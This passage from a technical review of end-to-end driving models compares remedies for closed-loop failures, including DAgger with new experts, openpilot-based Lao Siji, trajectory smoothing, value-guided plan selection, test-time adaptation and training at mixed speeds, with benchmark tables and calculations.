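Conventional DAgger raised the Success Rate by only 0.3 points, less than the effect of a single route, so labelling the model's own situations was not enough by itself. The model learned more from the new expert, even though that expert drives worse, with a Success Rate of 82% compared with 92% for the usual expert. This fits the theory of DAgger, whose guarantee depends on how well the model can imitate the expert. But the compared setups also differ in when the expert takes over, so the choice of expert may not account for all of the improvement. The differences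 between the four partial versions are too small to rank the components, since a Driving Score can change by about 5 points from run to run.

The gain was much larger on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with routes about ten times as long, where SimLingo's Driving Score doubled from 22 to 44. Small errors building up along a route would explain the larger gain.

On Fail2Drive, the Success Rate rose from 55% to 66% on routes with unfamiliar scenes and barely changed on familiar ones. In scenes that call for rarely practised behaviour, such as stopping at a blocked road, the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate rose from 31.2 to 62.0. The extra training included no fully blocked roads, so SimLingo's earlier failures at them came partly from too little practice in braking for hazards of any kind. The model still hit the wall across the road in four of five cases. In scenes where it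 should have ignored an object, its harmonic mean fell from 86.8 to 80.7. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it became too cautious near roadworks. Each scenario has only a few routes, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

### Correcting the steering but not the braking

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot's driving network, which could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at junctions. They added the route and the car's motion as inputs, left the image network unchanged, and trained about 5% of the weights. The resulting model, Lao Siji, is probably the same network as the openpilot model that passed the most turns on AlpaSim, since the two have the same NAVSIM scores.

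The researchers first trained the model on human recordings, then let it drive in scenes that AlpaSim rebuilds from camera logs. Wherever the car had drifted, a program with access to the map drew a smooth path back to the lane that took two to three seconds. The path kept or raised the speeds in the model's own plan, so the corrections taught steering but not braking. The researchers repeated this cycle of driving and retraining five times.

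The model was tested on 433 other scenes. Each scene was scored from 0 to 1 for progress, with an automatic 0 if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 m from its route. The average score was 0.377 for openpilot as released, 0.766 after training on recordings, and 0.907 after the corrections.

Between the last two stages, the steering corrections reduced steering failures from 56 scenes to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15. This is strong evidence that the steering failures came from a lack of recovery examples, and that more driving practice alone does not teach a model to brake.

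Removing individual parts had the following effects:

| Change to the final system | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No corrected states from the model's own driving | −0.117 |
| No artificially displaced recordings | −0.063 |
| No memory of the route | −0.042 |
| No rule that limits speed behind another vehicle | −0.150 |
| Speeds taken from the model's plan | −0.116 |

Without the rule for following other vehicles, the number of scenes with front collisions rose from 15 to 76. Much of the system's safety therefore came from this rule, which is conventional software that uses openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. The absolute scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same 433 scenes to choose and test their method.

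Displaced recordings are an older remedy. ChauffeurNet, a planner that Waymo presented in 2018, learned partly from recorded drives in which its developers had moved the car off its path and drawn a smooth return. For Lao Siji, the researchers shifted the car in 70,000 human recordings by up to 1 m sideways and a few degrees in heading, and kept the human's subsequent path as the target. These recordings helped even though the model also had corrections from its own driving. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because displacements cover the surroundings of every recorded frame, while the model's own drives cover only the places it happened to reach. They did not test this explanation, but it agrees with the theoretical result that imitation works better when recorded states are spread densely around the usual path.

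The comparison with other planners shows how little the open-loop ranking reveals about closed-loop driving.

| Model | PDM Score | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot as released | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

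The rank correlation with the PDM Score is −0.60 on AlpaSim, 0.31 on HUGSIM and 0.09 on Odyssey. As in the turning tests, the sample is small and the top two models on AlpaSim had been trained there. A comparison within one model family is more informative. After longer training on human recordings, an earlier version had the lowest displacement error in its family but caused more collisions and road departures.

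### Between the plan and the controller

A planned path can be close to the human one and still be hard for a car to follow. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the points VaVAM planned in one set of HUGSIM scenes broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. Most of these violations were in the middle of the plan, while its last point was comparatively reliable.

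The researchers added a step that reshapes each plan before the controller receives it. It keeps the car's recent positions and the plan's last point fixed, and moves the points between them to minimize

$$3S + 8C + 0.05D$$

Here $S$ penalizes abrupt changes in movement, $C$ penalizes sharp turns, and $D$ penalizes distance from the original plan. The step requires no training and no information about the road or other vehicles.

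Reshaping changed VaVAM's average displacement error by only 3 cm, but raised its HUGSIM score from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100 over the full test. UniAD's score rose from 26.8 to 32.4, even though its displacement error increased slightly. Three other planners, whose plans already respected most of the limits, gained between 1.6 and 2.8 points. This supports the explanation that the problem was plans that were hard for the car to follow.

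HUGSIM's score includes comfort, so smoother plans raise it directly. VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its route completion rose only from 40.9% to 45.2%. AlpaSim does not score comfort, but results there still improved clearly, from 11.0 to 24.5.

Changing AlpaSim's controller had an even larger effect. With a different controller and no reshaping, VaVAM scored 32.8, three times its original score. Reshaping then added only 6.4 points. The network's weights were the same throughout, so much of VaVAM's poor driving must have come from how the original controller followed the network's plans. Closed-loop results therefore measure a planner and its controller together, so a weak result does not always mean that the network chose a bad path.

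Even crude smoothing, which replaced each point on the planned path with an average of its neighbours, raised VaVAM's score on one part of HUGSIM from 23.1 to 31.7. The full method raised it to 39.6. The full method added 36.2 points on easy scenes but only 1.2 on hard ones, possibly because smoothing a path cannot add a stop that the planner left out.

### Choosing among several plans

Poor driving in a rebuilt scene could also come from flaws in the rendered images. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three planners had almost the same displacement error on rendered images as on real ones. UniAD's error became much larger once it was driving, so rendering was not the main cause of its failures, at least near the recorded path.

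To collect training data for their remedy, the researchers let a planner drive in HUGSIM while they rotated its plans by up to 10 degrees, shortened them and added noise. They recorded the camera view and the reward that followed each altered plan. With this data they trained an adapter, which generates corrections to a plan, and a value model, which predicts a plan's future reward for following the route, staying near the lane, avoiding collisions and keeping a suitable speed. During driving, the adapter generates 20 plans and the car follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

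The two added networks were trained on scenes from Singapore. The table gives HUGSIM scores for 70 scenes in Boston and for 10 scenes in which other vehicles create a hazard.

| Planner | Boston, original | Boston, adapted | Hazards, original | Hazards, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 22.2 | 60.9 | 4.5 | 70.4 |
| VAD | 29.3 | 61.2 | 16.0 | 74.7 |
| LTF | 41.9 | 57.0 | 24.2 | 56.3 |

Boston was new to the added networks but probably not to UniAD and VAD, which were trained on nuScenes drives in Boston and Singapore. The test also favours the method because the value model was trained in the same simulator and predicts rewards similar to those in HUGSIM's score.

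For UniAD in Boston, the value model scored 60.9 with or without the adapter. Leaving out the reward for avoiding collisions made almost no difference (60.8), but leaving out the reward for staying near the lane reduced the score to 43.2. Without the reward for following the route, the score fell to 5.1 because the car hardly moved. Most of the improvement on ordinary roads therefore came from keeping to the route and lane. In the hazard scenes, however, the adapter raised route completion by about 20%.

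### Adapting during the drive

All these remedies prepare the system before the drive. Fang and colleagues, who measured how snow and noise affect planners, also let six planners adjust themselves while processing recorded drives.

At each frame, Fang and colleagues' method recomputes the plan from the previous frame and compares the current position that plan predicts with the car's actual position. It also measures how uncertain the planner's perception is. The method then adjusts a few scaling weights to reduce the prediction error and the uncertainty, and reverses the adjustment if the recomputed prediction has not improved. Fang and colleagues report adjusting 0.11% of the weights, but their counts give about 0.011%.

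Under heavy image noise, adaptation on average recovered 36.4% of the lost displacement accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions. The first average is high largely because CoIRL-AD recovered 94.8% of a loss of only about 2 cm. Without that planner, the average is 24.7%. UniAD, which recovered 29.5%, is more typical.

Adaptation also made some results worse. With random position errors of about 4 m and heading errors of about 10 degrees, UniAD's displacement error rose from 4.05 to 4.06 m, although collisions fell. In snow, the share of its plans with a collision within the first second rose from 0.38% to 0.48%. When the researchers adapted UniAD to image noise using only the position comparison, its displacement error fell from 1.38 to 1.29 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. These changes in collision rate are small and may be due to chance.

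The test on recorded drives probably overstates the benefit. A human drove the car in those recordings, so each comparison between the plan and the car's actual position gives the planner a slightly delayed human example. If the planner were driving, the car would roughly follow its plan, so even a bad plan could match the car's position. In the NAVSIM test, where the planner could adapt only once before each plan, the gains were small. Noise lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 9.9 points, and adaptation recovered 0.8. Fang and colleagues also describe a closed-loop drive in which adaptation prevented a collision, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case.

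### Rewards instead of an expert

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to show the right action. The model tries out driving behaviours $\tau$, a reward $R(\tau)$ scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a model that has already learned by imitation, Yang and colleagues write the goal in a form equivalent to

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

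where $\Omega$ usually measures how far the model has moved from the original one and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. They note that fixed rules for the reward are cheap and easy to reproduce but often miss qualities such as whether a car yields at the right moment.

There appears to be no controlled comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning under an unfamiliar condition. Zhong and colleagues list MindDrive, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with a Success Rate of 55.09% on Bench2Drive, compared with 73.51% for RoG-DAgger. But the two started from different models, so the difference does not show which kind of training works better.

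The experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closer, though they tested their planner in the city where it had trained. After imitation training, rewarding the planner for the driving it executed improved its closed-loop driving, while rewarding it for whole plans made that driving worse. Training on the consequences of the model's own actions seems to have mattered more than using rewards. DAgger also trains on those consequences, which may explain why both it and rewards for executed driving can work.

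Reinforcement learning can train a model at an unfamiliar speed without recordings of anyone driving at it, because a simulator can reward the model's own driving. The simulator's accuracy then limits what the model learns, so it must reproduce tyre behaviour, delays and traffic well at that speed.

### Which remedies have faced a new speed

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on new scenes, simulators or images, but not at a speed chosen to be outside the training data. Lao Siji had a weak, unplanned test of a change in speed. Gao and colleagues point out that after they removed the rule for following other vehicles, the car drove at different speeds from those at which they had collected its corrections. Steering failures rose only from 16 scenes to 19, but the new speeds may still have been within the range of the human recordings.

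Label-shifting was tested more directly, since Uduste's fastest model car drove about 12% faster than the human it had learned from. Speed scoring also made cars drive faster, but probably only at speeds already in their training data.

Some remedies would need changes before such a test. For example, RoG-DAgger's expert checks its escape paths with a vehicle model that ignores tyre slip, so at high speed it could recommend swerves that a real car can't make.

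The path refinement by Zhang and colleagues has a different problem. Its turn penalty depends on the cross product of successive path segments, which for a car at speed $v$ on a bend of radius $R$, with points $\Delta t$ seconds apart, is about

$$c = \frac{(v\,\Delta t)^3}{R}$$

The penalty applies when $c$ exceeds 0.5 m². With points half a second apart on a bend of 100 m radius, $c$ is 0.16 m² at 5 m/s, 1.25 m² at 10 m/s and 10 m² at 20 m/s. The penalty therefore does not apply to this bend at 5 m/s, but at 20 m/s the bend counts as a very sharp turn, and the penalty might flatten a correct path. Measuring curvature per metre would avoid this.

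### Training on several speeds

The most obvious remedy is to record driving at several speeds, so that a model also learns to recover from the positions the car reaches at each speed. Roosild's teacher model succeeded at both test speeds, which is encouraging, but Roosild did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained at one speed.

Training on recordings from mixed speeds doesn't enable a single-frame model to determine how fast the car is going. If the same image requires different steering at two speeds, training with a squared error teaches the model the average of the two commands. For example, if a car needs a wheel angle of 1.91° on a bend at 10 m/s and 2.83° at 20 m/s, a model trained on equal numbers of frames from both speeds learns 2.37°, which is wrong by 0.46° at either speed. With equal numbers of laps, the slower drives supply twice as many frames, and the average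 falls to 2.22°. Training with an absolute error would instead push the model toward the more common command.

The same compromise affects the timing of turns. If a car should steer 1 m before the bend at 5 m/s and 3 m before it at 15 m/s, a single-frame model trained on both speeds learns to apply part of the steering at 3 m and the rest at 1 m, which is wrong at either speed.

A single-frame model also cannot tell how fast it is moving, so its steering corrections must be stable at the highest speed it drives. With a delay of 0.2 s, the simple steering model from the theory becomes unstable if its correction strength $w$ exceeds 0.32 per metre at 10 m/s or 0.16 per metre at 20 m/s. For a single-frame model that drives at both speeds, $w$ cannot exceed 0.16 per metre, so at 10 m/s it must return to its lane more gradually than it otherwise could.

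A speed reading or a planned path avoids most of these compromises within the recorded range, though a model may rely too heavily on the speed reading.

Training on mixed speeds can increase the steering error above the recorded range. The same bend requires about 3.5° at 25 m/s. A single-frame model trained only at 20 m/s would output 2.83°, about 0.7° too little, while one trained equally at 10 and 20 m/s would output 2.37°, about 1.1° too little. The second model may still drive better if it learned from its more varied recordings how to recover from the resulting drift. Only a closed-loop test at 25 m/s could establish this.
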